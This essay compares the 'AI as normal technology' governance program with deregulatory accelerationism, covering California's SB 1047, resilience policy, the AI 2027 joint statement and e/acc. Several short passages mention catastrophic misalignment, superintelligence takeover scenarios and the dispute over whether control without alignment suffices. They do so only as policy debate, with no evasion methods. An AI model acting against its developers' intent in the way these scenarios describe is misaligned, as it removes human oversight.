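# Normal-Technology AI Governance and Deregulatory Accelerationism: How They Differ

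## Two positions that oppose pauses and licensing

Since 2023, policymakers and researchers have argued over whether governments should halt work on the most powerful AI systems, or at least require companies to get permission before building or releasing them. Two groups reject both ideas. The first sees AI as a powerful technology of a familiar kind. It wants governments to regulate the harm AI does in use, become more competent, and keep control over AI from becoming concentrated. The second wants AI to develop faster, because its members think speed is good in itself or vital to national power. This position is called accelerationism, and its supporters usually favor deregulation, which means removing rules, blocking new ones or reducing enforcement. The two groups end up on the same side when a legislature considers an AI safety bill, and outsiders often mistake them for a single group.

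### AI as normal technology, and the view it opposes

The first position takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still transform an economy. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea, which utopian and dystopian forecasts both tend to assume, that AI resembles a separate species with a course of its own.

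"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI affects the economy in stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products, and people and firms adopt them. Use then spreads through the economy, a process called diffusion. The last stages are slow because organizations have to change along with the tool. The paper's main historical example is electricity, which barely showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners had rearranged whole plants around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

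In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor summarized the thesis as the claim that a long causal chain connects more capable models to effects on society. They argued that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so many people along the chain can intervene. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords. But an email provider can still filter suspicious messages, a browser can block the malicious site, and an employer can train its staff.

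The speed of technical progress therefore matters less than most commentary assumes, and the *Guide* says explicitly that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. This makes the view harder to test than it looks, because the evidence against it would have to come from adoption, above all rapid adoption in consequential work, which the two had not seen when they wrote the original essay in early 2025.

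Narayanan and Kapoor call the rival position the superintelligence view. People who hold it expect AI systems that act on their own and far exceed human abilities, and they doubt that anyone could reliably control such a system. They see the danger in the development stage, so they want to act before a dangerous model exists. Some want to pause development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

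Other measures aim to limit who has powerful AI so that governments can monitor it. Narayanan and Kapoor call these measures "nonproliferation" and include export controls, licenses to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, which is why people who fear superintelligence may want to ban these models. It is also much of the reason people who fear a concentrated market may want to encourage them.

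### Licensing, preemption and moratoriums

Licensing requires a developer to get the government's permission before training or releasing a model. Proceeding without permission is illegal, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A duty to test a model or publish a safety plan is less restrictive, as long as the developer can proceed without waiting for official approval.

Pauses and licensing apply before anyone has been harmed, so lawyers call them *ex ante* rules. Rules that take effect afterward are *ex post*, such as liability, which makes whoever caused an injury pay for it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Narayanan and Kapoor answer, following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, that *ex ante* approaches suit AI badly because nobody can establish the risks well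 before deployment. They think liability has limits too, because the cause of a harm is often uncertain. They favor resilience, which combines the two approaches by preparing early to limit damage later. The dispute between the two views is therefore about more than whether to act before or after harm.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state rules by replacing them with a national standard, or it can forbid states to act without setting a standard of its own. "Moratorium" has had two nearly opposite uses, one for restraining developers and one for restraining regulators. The 2023 letter called for a government moratorium on training if the laboratories would not pause voluntarily. In federal disputes since 2025, the word has meant a ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years. "Pause" is clearer for the first use, leaving "moratorium"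 for the second.

### California's SB 1047

The two groups became hard to tell apart in 2024, over a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. The version that both houses passed at the end of August, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered only very large models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of an earlier version.

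Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of that protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and a few harms of similar gravity. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these harms, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

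These strict requirements did not amount to licensing. No official had to approve a model, and developers had up to thirty days *after* release to send the attorney general their first statement of compliance. The largest civil penalties, up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, applied only where a violation had caused injury, death or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The committee's staff had written in June that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime". That was not quite accurate for the June version, which, starting in 2028, would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release. The final text required the annual audit instead.

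For open-weight models, the bill came closer to nonproliferation. It required the original developer to consider what modified copies might do, until someone else had spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations on further training. The committee's staff doubted that anyone could give assurances about such a wide range of modifications. They noted that a model's behavior can begin to change after further training on about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), while GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion, according to leaked figures. A cautious company might well have decided to stop publishing weights. Another common fear, that every downloaded copy would need a kill switch, was less justified because the shutdown duty in the final text applied only to models under the developer's control.

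The bill's backers were largely people worried about AI catastrophe. One sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organization had published a one-sentence statement in 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who signed that statement, called the bill "a positive and reasonable step" in Fortune (2024). Some opponents reacted to the backers as much as to the text. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of supporters tied to effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement much concerned with existential risk, as "EA just doing EA things".

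Companies and investors objected to SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener called that last claim a "tired argument" because the bill would bind any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters (Fortune, 2024). Anjney Midha (2024) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that the bill regulated AI "at the model level" and made developers liable for what others did with their models. The newsletter From the New World made the accelerationist objection, warning that the bill would cede control to "unelected decels", slang for people who want to decelerate technology.

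Some opponents of California's AI bill still supported regulating AI. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) feared that it would hurt open-source work and the parts of the field already at a disadvantage. She also wrote that she did not oppose AI governance and that legislation was essential to developing AI safely (also in Fortune China, 2024). In an *Open Letter* asking for a veto, 228 signatories led by Berkeley academics said they favored thoughtful regulation grounded in evidence. Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but that this bill was not one of them.

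Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, came closest to the normal-technology position. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she objected that the bill prioritized hypothetical existential risks over demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. She cited research by Kapoor and colleagues to argue that the evidence of catastrophic harm was thin. She supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster.

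The bill's many opponents often repeated one another's arguments. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications", which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would write a year later. The day after Li's essay appeared, the chamber publicized it in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. In its letter, OpenAI quoted Lofgren on California's prosperity and the risk of companies leaving, but left out her complaint that the bill neglected harms AI was already doing, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

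Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied stringent standards even to a large system's basic functions (California Governor's Office, 2024, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*). He added in his veto message, quoted by The Hill, that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

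Newsom's reasons for the veto look like normal-technology reasons, and his other decisions fit that position better than they fit deregulation. In the month before the veto, he had signed 17 bills on generative AI, including rules on deepfakes, performers' digital likenesses and health insurers' use of algorithms to decide on care. He also asked a group of experts, including Li, to work out guardrails for the technology. The group published its final report in June 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025), and in September Newsom signed SB 53, a successor bill that built on the report (California Governor's Office, 2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 described a narrower approach based on transparency, in which large developers publish their safety protocols but the state does not dictate their contents.

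Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people skeptical of catastrophic risk "coalesced in 2024", especially during the debate over California's SB 1047, when the AI safety coalition was already well established. They divide the bill's opponents into self-interested companies and "scholars and advocates for progress". They report that many in the second group thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority based on premises those opponents did not share.

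That is an impression from experience, not a count. It also sorts people by motive, and motive does not distinguish the normal-technology position from the accelerationist one. An investor may sincerely believe in open models, and an advocate for progress may want many AI laws or almost none.

What people say they would accept is a better guide, though an imperfect one. In *The New "Normal"* (2026), a review of the pair's work for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm reads them as opposing only overly aggressive safety laws like SB 1047, and not objecting to laws on present harms such as deepfakes or labor displacement. But OpenAI's letter also allowed that states might legislate on deepfakes and on bias in hiring, and such a concession is easy to make in a letter against a different bill. When two groups oppose the same bill and members of both say they favor other rules, it takes other evidence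 to show that the groups want different things.

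## What the normal-technology program asks governments to do

Narayanan and Kapoor set out most of what they want from governments in the last part of their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They ask what governments should do if AI is a normal technology, knowing that many people will continue to believe it isn't. They do not present their answer as a complete plan for governing AI.

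That disagreement matters for policy because a defense against one kind of risk can make the other worse. Nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it leaves everyone dependent on a few suppliers. Encouraging open-weight models reduces that dependence but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that governments can simply compromise between the two approaches, although some measures, such as transparency, help whichever view is right.

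### Deciding without agreed probabilities

One standard way to decide under uncertainty is to calculate expected utility. For each policy, the analyst multiplies the value *U* of each possible outcome by its probability *p* and adds up the results, then picks the policy with the highest total. A 10 percent chance of an outcome worth *U* therefore counts the same as a certain outcome worth 0.1*U*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI safety community relies heavily on estimates of such probabilities, especially that of human extinction.

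Suppose a restriction costs society *C* and would prevent a catastrophe that has probability *p* and would cost *L*. The restriction is worth having if *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If the catastrophe would cost a thousand times as much as the restriction, the threshold is 0.1 percent. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1 percent should then support the restriction, and one who puts it at 0.01 percent should oppose it.

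Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound way to choose between such forecasters. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of similar accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. For AI catastrophe, there is no useful set of past cases and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgments, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

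The other quantities are no more certain. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to a restriction, and some restrictions might make catastrophe more likely, which would reverse the result. The size of the loss, *L*, also depends on moral values. People who count all the future lives that extinction would prevent may set *L* so high that nothing else in the calculation matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 percent forecast of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects events that have not happened yet. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid and call such risks "speculative". In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI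 system causes disaster by acting against the intent of its developer or user. The true risk may be zero, and research could help show whether it is. The comparison is a good argument for research but a weaker one for holding off on restrictions, because astronomers knew how long they had and which measurements would settle the matter, and nobody knows either of those things about misalignment.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes two principles in place of the calculation. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept, and avoiding restrictions on freedom that some of them could reasonably reject. It draws on the liberal idea that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs. Requiring a license to develop AI therefore needs more justification than spending public money on defenses, even if someone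 calculates that both would do equal good. Robustness means preferring policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

Value pluralism is not fully neutral, because the second half of the principle protects people only from restrictions, not from risks. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could reasonably object to others building it. That objection would count under the first half, which calls for policies acceptable to everyone, but not under the second.

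Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce the uncertainty by funding research on what happens after AI models are deployed, such as how criminals actually use them, about which little is known. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports, so its coverage depends on what journalists consider newsworthy. Governments could also require better monitoring, pay researchers with opposing views to work together, and tell researchers which evidence would be useful. Officials would judge every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce. This test can favor either side in a dispute. For example, outsiders can study open-weight models more easily, but companies can more easily monitor how people use proprietary ones.

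### Four ways to govern a new technology

The overall strategy, resilience, comes from two legal scholars at Arizona State University. *Resilience* (Marchant and Stevens, 2017) compares four approaches to emerging technologies, sorting them by whether they take effect before or after harm occurs and whether they tend to permit a technology or hold it back. It also gives an example of where each approach fits best.

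| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Before harm** | Risk analysis: a new chemical | Precaution: genetic modification of a flu virus |
| **After harm** | Resilience: artificial intelligence | Liability: a self-driving car accident |

Risk analysis means estimating a danger from scientific evidence and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It suits new chemicals, which laboratories can test, but works badly when data are scarce. Marchant and Stevens cite risk estimates for dioxins and furans, two groups of toxic chemicals, that relied on the same experimental evidence but differed 1,600-fold depending on the assumptions.

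Precaution means holding a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply it to experiments that make the H5N1 flu virus more contagious, since an escaped virus could do catastrophic and irreversible harm. Their main objection to precaution is that it usually ignores the harm of going without a useful technology.

Liability compensates victims only if they can prove who caused the harm. A person with lung damage from carbon nanotubes, which are used in many products, would have to identify the manufacturer responsible and prove causation with very few studies to draw on. The damage might also take decades to appear, and the company could have closed by then.

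Resilience is the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In a storm, a resilient power grid leaves fewer homes without electricity and restores it sooner. Marchant and Stevens list procedural tools for resilience, such as laws that expire unless renewed and monitoring of products after they go on sale. They also list physical or financial tools, such as stockpiles, backup systems and kill switches.

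In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Marchant and Stevens assigned AI to resilience because they considered the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant" and the benefits large. They also wrote that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Their framework therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor only if catastrophe is remote. Someone who holds the superintelligence view could accept the rest of the table but move AI to the same box as the flu virus.

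Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience more broadly than Marchant and Stevens, who wanted it to limit the severity and length of harm and left prevention mostly to risk analysis and precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor also want resilience to make shocks less likely to cause any harm. Their examples of shocks include the theft of a model's weights and the release of an open-weight model that suddenly gives many people a dangerous capability. Under this wider definition, resilience can include a good deal of ordinary regulation.

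### Resilience in practice

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides resilience policies into four groups:

- **Protecting society's foundations.** Governments would support the institutions democracy depends on, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and equitable labor markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond.** This group includes research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, public AI literacy, international cooperation, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems.
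- **Defending against particular harms.** Examples are early warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, legal protection for outside researchers, mandatory reporting of adverse events, and whistleblower protection.
- **Dispersing AI and its oversight.** Governments would promote competition, including through open models, make AI widely available for defense, and spread oversight among several regulators, an arrangement called polycentric governance.

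Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they would help no matter how AI develops. They concede that the last group would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

Dispersal therefore fails their own test of robustness, since it could do harm if their main assumption is wrong. They recommend pursuing it "cautiously" and being ready to change course. A government can reverse some of these policies, for example by merging regulators or ending a subsidy, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

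In May 2026 the pair gave more detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They want investment in AI-assisted security testing to protect schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses from cyberattacks, since these often lack the capacity to defend themselves. They would also extend bug bounties (payments to people who find and report security flaws) beyond technology companies' products. To guard against biological attacks, they propose better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of access to dangerous materials. To find gaps in the defenses, trusted experts would also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

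Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. For years, such tools have worked at a scale no human can match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years were rougher, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

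They also write that resilience, unlike limits on what companies may release, does not impose costs on AI companies. That is true of better security for hospitals, but not of transparency requirements or incident reporting, which they had counted as resilience a year earlier and which cost companies money.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the September 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that powerful technologies have unpredictable effects because people and institutions respond to them in complicated ways. AI companions and the delusions that some people called "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized by then. Institutions therefore have to react quickly to harms that nobody foresaw. Some readers had taken the word "normal" to mean that governments need do little, and Narayanan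 and Kapoor replied that their point was not "nothing to see here, move along".

Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that they had presented resilience as a response to possible catastrophes and should have made clearer that it is also important for dealing with more diffuse harms. In an ideal world, they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". Misreadings of the phrase "normal technology" may still be useful, since Ohm's review for Jotwell predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

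### Regulation that helps AI spread

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to use AI widely, and they think this will take deliberate effort. In a set of World Bank slides that shares the title of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan condensed the advice to "promote diffusion, not innovation", meaning that governments should focus less on speeding up invention and more on helping people put existing inventions to good use.

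"AI as Normal Technology" calls the choice between regulation and diffusion a "false tradeoff". It accepts that clumsy rules can block useful applications, for instance by treating every task in a field such as insurance as equally dangerous, but argues that other rules help a technology spread. It cites the ESIGN Act of 2000, a federal law that made electronic signatures and records legally valid and so helped people trust online transactions. It also cites the Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small drones, which clarified how liability law applied to them. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly.

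Both examples show that a rule can remove doubt about what is legal, but regulation may still slow adoption in other cases. The ESIGN Act mainly gave legal force to something people already wanted to do, and few deregulators would oppose that. For drones, Narayanan and Kapoor offer no comparison that separates the effect of the rules from the effect of cheaper or better machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal for news publishers is more contentious. Chatbots could include more journalism, but publishers distrust AI companies and cannot bargain with them collectively. Narayanan and Kapoor call many existing deals exploitative and suggest mandatory negotiation overseen by a regulator. Better deals would probably cost AI companies more, but might bring more journalism into their products. Narayanan and Kapoor say protecting publishers is arguably the more important reason for the policy.

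Governments can also fund what Narayanan and Kapoor call the complements of automation, things that become more valuable as machines do more. Examples are workforce training, open government data and a reliable electricity grid. Private companies are likely to underinvest in these because everyone shares the benefits. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also favor stronger social safety nets, partly to reduce public anxiety about AI, and say governments should consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed.

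The normal-technology program began by defending regulation, but its newer work puts more weight on changing old rules, including removing some. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a nonprofit research organization in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that resilience "must become central" and that institutions need serious reform. They criticized people who treat existing professions and regulations as fixed. They objected to bans on legal advice from AI and to resistance to self-driving cars, which they described as safer than human drivers, and asked whether drug testing could become faster.

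### Common ground with *AI 2027*

Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped that people with very different expectations could agree on the "no regret" policies. In November 2025 they tested that hope in a joint statement with some of their best-known opponents, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini organized and first drafted the statement, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

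Five of the statement's eleven points are forecasts. The signatories agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it might soon match experts on most existing benchmarks yet still fail at simple errands. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. All the signatories thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, and the median estimates of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Their forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 already looks wrong, because in 2026 AI systems solved open problems in mathematics, some of them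 from a single prompt.

The other six points mostly concern policy, and few of them depend on those dates. The signatories want the law to require developers of the most advanced systems to disclose their safety measures. They also want independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a legal safe harbor for outside safety researchers. Governments would hire technical experts and help evaluate models, particularly where national security is at stake. No current AI system would have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers. The signatories welcome the spread of AI through the economy, but say it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid AI capability gains in secret.

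They also agreed that alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, remains unsolved and should not be the only line of defense. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect other defenses to help manage even advanced AI, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those defenses to fail as systems become superhuman. The latter group's separate reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough.

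Across these documents, Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory transparency, audits, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 1047 contained several similar measures. Their list does not include the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

### What a deregulator would refuse

Deregulators also endorse some rules. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, favors "sensible, light-touch regulation" that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Narayanan took a similar-sounding position in an interview published by O'Reilly, saying that AI safety needs no pause or ban on open-source AI and is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions".

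Even resilience can support a deregulatory approach. Marchant and Stevens called it complementary to "permissionless innovation", the policy analyst Adam Thierer's principle that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Thierer would address most problems only after they appear. Resilience can provide a backstop for that approach, but someone has to fund it in advance, and regulators need reports of what is going wrong.

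A deregulator could accept much of the program. Open models, open government data, better electricity grids and wider use of AI by defenders restrict nobody. Legal protection for safety researchers removes a threat of lawsuits. The proposals to loosen rules on AI legal advice and speed up drug testing are ones a deregulator might make. Deregulators would disagree about public research and workforce training, depending on their views on government spending.

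Supporters of light-touch rules would probably reject measures that place duties or costs on AI companies. The clearest cases are taxes to support journalism and compulsory bargaining with publishers, because they take money or bargaining power from the companies and give it to others. Mandatory transparency, audits and incident reports are less clear. Supporters of light-touch rules might accept them in a federal law, but the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from imposing many of them. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, it would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically target AI models or systems. A state law requiring AI developers to report incidents would be one such law.

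People can also support these policies without sharing the view behind them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI "deeply wrong" but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that the United States must not slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their weapons. That is close to an accelerationist argument, and it shows why people who agree about open models or the dangers of central control may still disagree about taxes and reporting duties.

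### What the authors have said about federal policy

Narayanan and Kapoor comment most directly on recent federal policy in the May 2026 essay, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had asked whether AI was normal. By their account, he accepted their view that its economic effects are slow but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it is precautionary, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

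By that measure, the two were fairly relaxed about a rumored executive order on voluntary testing before release. They wrote that, if done well, it could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. They considered chip export controls a modest measure about which reasonable people could disagree, though a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They were more worried by the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which they cited as an example of state control over AI companies. They also complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or safe harbors, even though people on both sides of the debate about AI's future supported them. They said this was partly because the government had become bad at ordinary policymaking.

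Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that the June 2 order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system under a framework the administration had not published. Narayanan and Kapoor's mild verdict in May was about voluntary testing. In the same essay, they listed licensing among the more demanding measures that a serious attempt at nonproliferation would require.

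The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes no position on the AI Action Plan or the attempts to override state AI laws. Neither author appears to have published a position on preemption elsewhere. Their preference for several competing regulators over a single one suggests they would dislike a federal ban on state AI laws. But they have also warned against badly designed regulation, and a reader could use that warning to defend a single national standard.

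## What accelerationists and deregulators want

People who want AI to develop faster have different reasons. Effective accelerationists and the investor Marc Andreessen see technological growth as a moral good. Adam Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, trusts existing law to deal with most of the harm. Vice President JD Vance and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, want the United States to stay ahead of China. Many people hold more than one of these views, and the industry's campaign money supports a mixture of them. But the views rest on different expectations of AI and imply quite different roles for government.

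### Growth as a moral good

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history, traces it to a May 2022 post by "Beff Jezos". This was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had led work on quantum machine learning at Google X and later founded a computing startup. In *Accelerate or Die!*, a friendly podcast interview, the investor Joe Lonsdale introduced e/acc as a reaction to the degrowth movement and to "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in disaster.

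In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders of e/acc, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), base their argument on physics. They cite Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of it. They see life as one result, and markets and civilizations as better and better ways of capturing energy, and conclude that the universe favors larger and more intelligent civilizations. They argue that people should help this process along and distrust central control, because it reduces the variety from which better arrangements emerge.

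Even if matter tends toward greater energy use, that would not make greater energy use good, any more than the tendency of bodies to age makes aging good. And if such growth were inevitable, there would be little need for a movement to promote it. The argument against central control is better, and it does not depend on thermodynamics. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a version of it in the 1940s, when he argued that no planner can gather the scattered knowledge that millions of people use in their own decisions.

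Beff Jezos and bayeslord say they have no special loyalty to biological life, and they expect intelligence to spread to other materials. In effect, they expect something like superintelligence and welcome it. Their forecast is closer to that of the people they call doomers than to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the idea that superintelligence is coming. An effective accelerationist and a supporter of a pause can agree that machines will soon surpass people and disagree only about whether that is good.

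*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) gave the movement's conclusions a more conventional economic basis. Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and Andreessen Horowitz, argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth over the long run. In his view, growth pays for everything else a society wants, including welfare for the vulnerable. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their inventions create, while the rest goes to other people.

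Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) highlighted the manifesto's vision of 50 billion people settling other planets. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) rejected Andreessen's denials that it was political or utopian. Andreessen's firm was still promoting the essay on January 1, 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation about it from October 2023.

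The manifesto's central claim about AI policy is that slowing AI kills people. Andreessen names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could reduce, and calls deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". By this reasoning, if a technology would prevent *D* deaths a year, a rule that delays its use by *T* years causes about *D* × *T* deaths. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. If self-driving cars could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 600,000 deaths.

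This is a serious argument, and critics of slow drug approval have used it for decades. But *T* measures the delay in use, not in research. Pausing the training of larger language models for six months would lead to more road deaths only if it delayed self-driving cars. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion, those cars are more often delayed by road tests, insurers and local permission. The argument therefore works better against rules that keep a proven product off the market than against limits on developing the most advanced models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made the first kind of complaint when they criticized resistance to self-driving cars.

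The calculation also leaves out any deaths that AI might cause. In a world of 8 billion people, lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, far more than the 600,000 in the example. Andreessen therefore has to show that catastrophe is not a real prospect. He tried to in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", where he wrote that AI is a machine with no desires of its own and that fearing it will decide to kill us is a category error.

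That makes Andreessen hard to classify. In the essay, he describes AI as a tool that people control, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. In the manifesto, he wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", which sounds much more like Beff Jezos.

Andreessen does accept some rules. He wrote in the June essay that most malicious uses of AI are already crimes, and that governments should work with companies to use AI for defense, a proposal that resembles resilience. The manifesto lists as enemies monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Andreessen suspects large AI companies of seeking safety rules to gain this protection. He gives the state a narrow role at home but wants it to join with industry to beat China. The e/acc founders give the state an even smaller role, and their *Notes* contain little that a legislator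 could turn into a bill.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has a more practical program that doesn't depend on a theory of the universe. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that the burden of proof should fall on a technology's critics rather than its inventors.

Thierer's best argument is that people notice when a new product injures someone, but not what they lose when a rule stops an inventor from trying something. Officials who plan around worst cases will therefore tend to forbid too much and rarely find out that they were wrong. His main example is the commercial internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. American companies went on to dominate the industry.

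It is uncertain how much of that success came from the policy, because American startups also had more venture capital than European ones and a large home market with one main language. Congress also limited what the courts could do when it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Thierer counts that law among the reasons for the internet's success, but it means the government did not simply wait for harm and then let the courts deal with it.

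Thierer expects AI to resemble earlier information technologies such as computers and the internet. He thinks it will disrupt work and habits, some people will panic, and society will adjust. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving or on AI being an independent force in history. His view is the closest in this section to Narayanan and Kapoor's.
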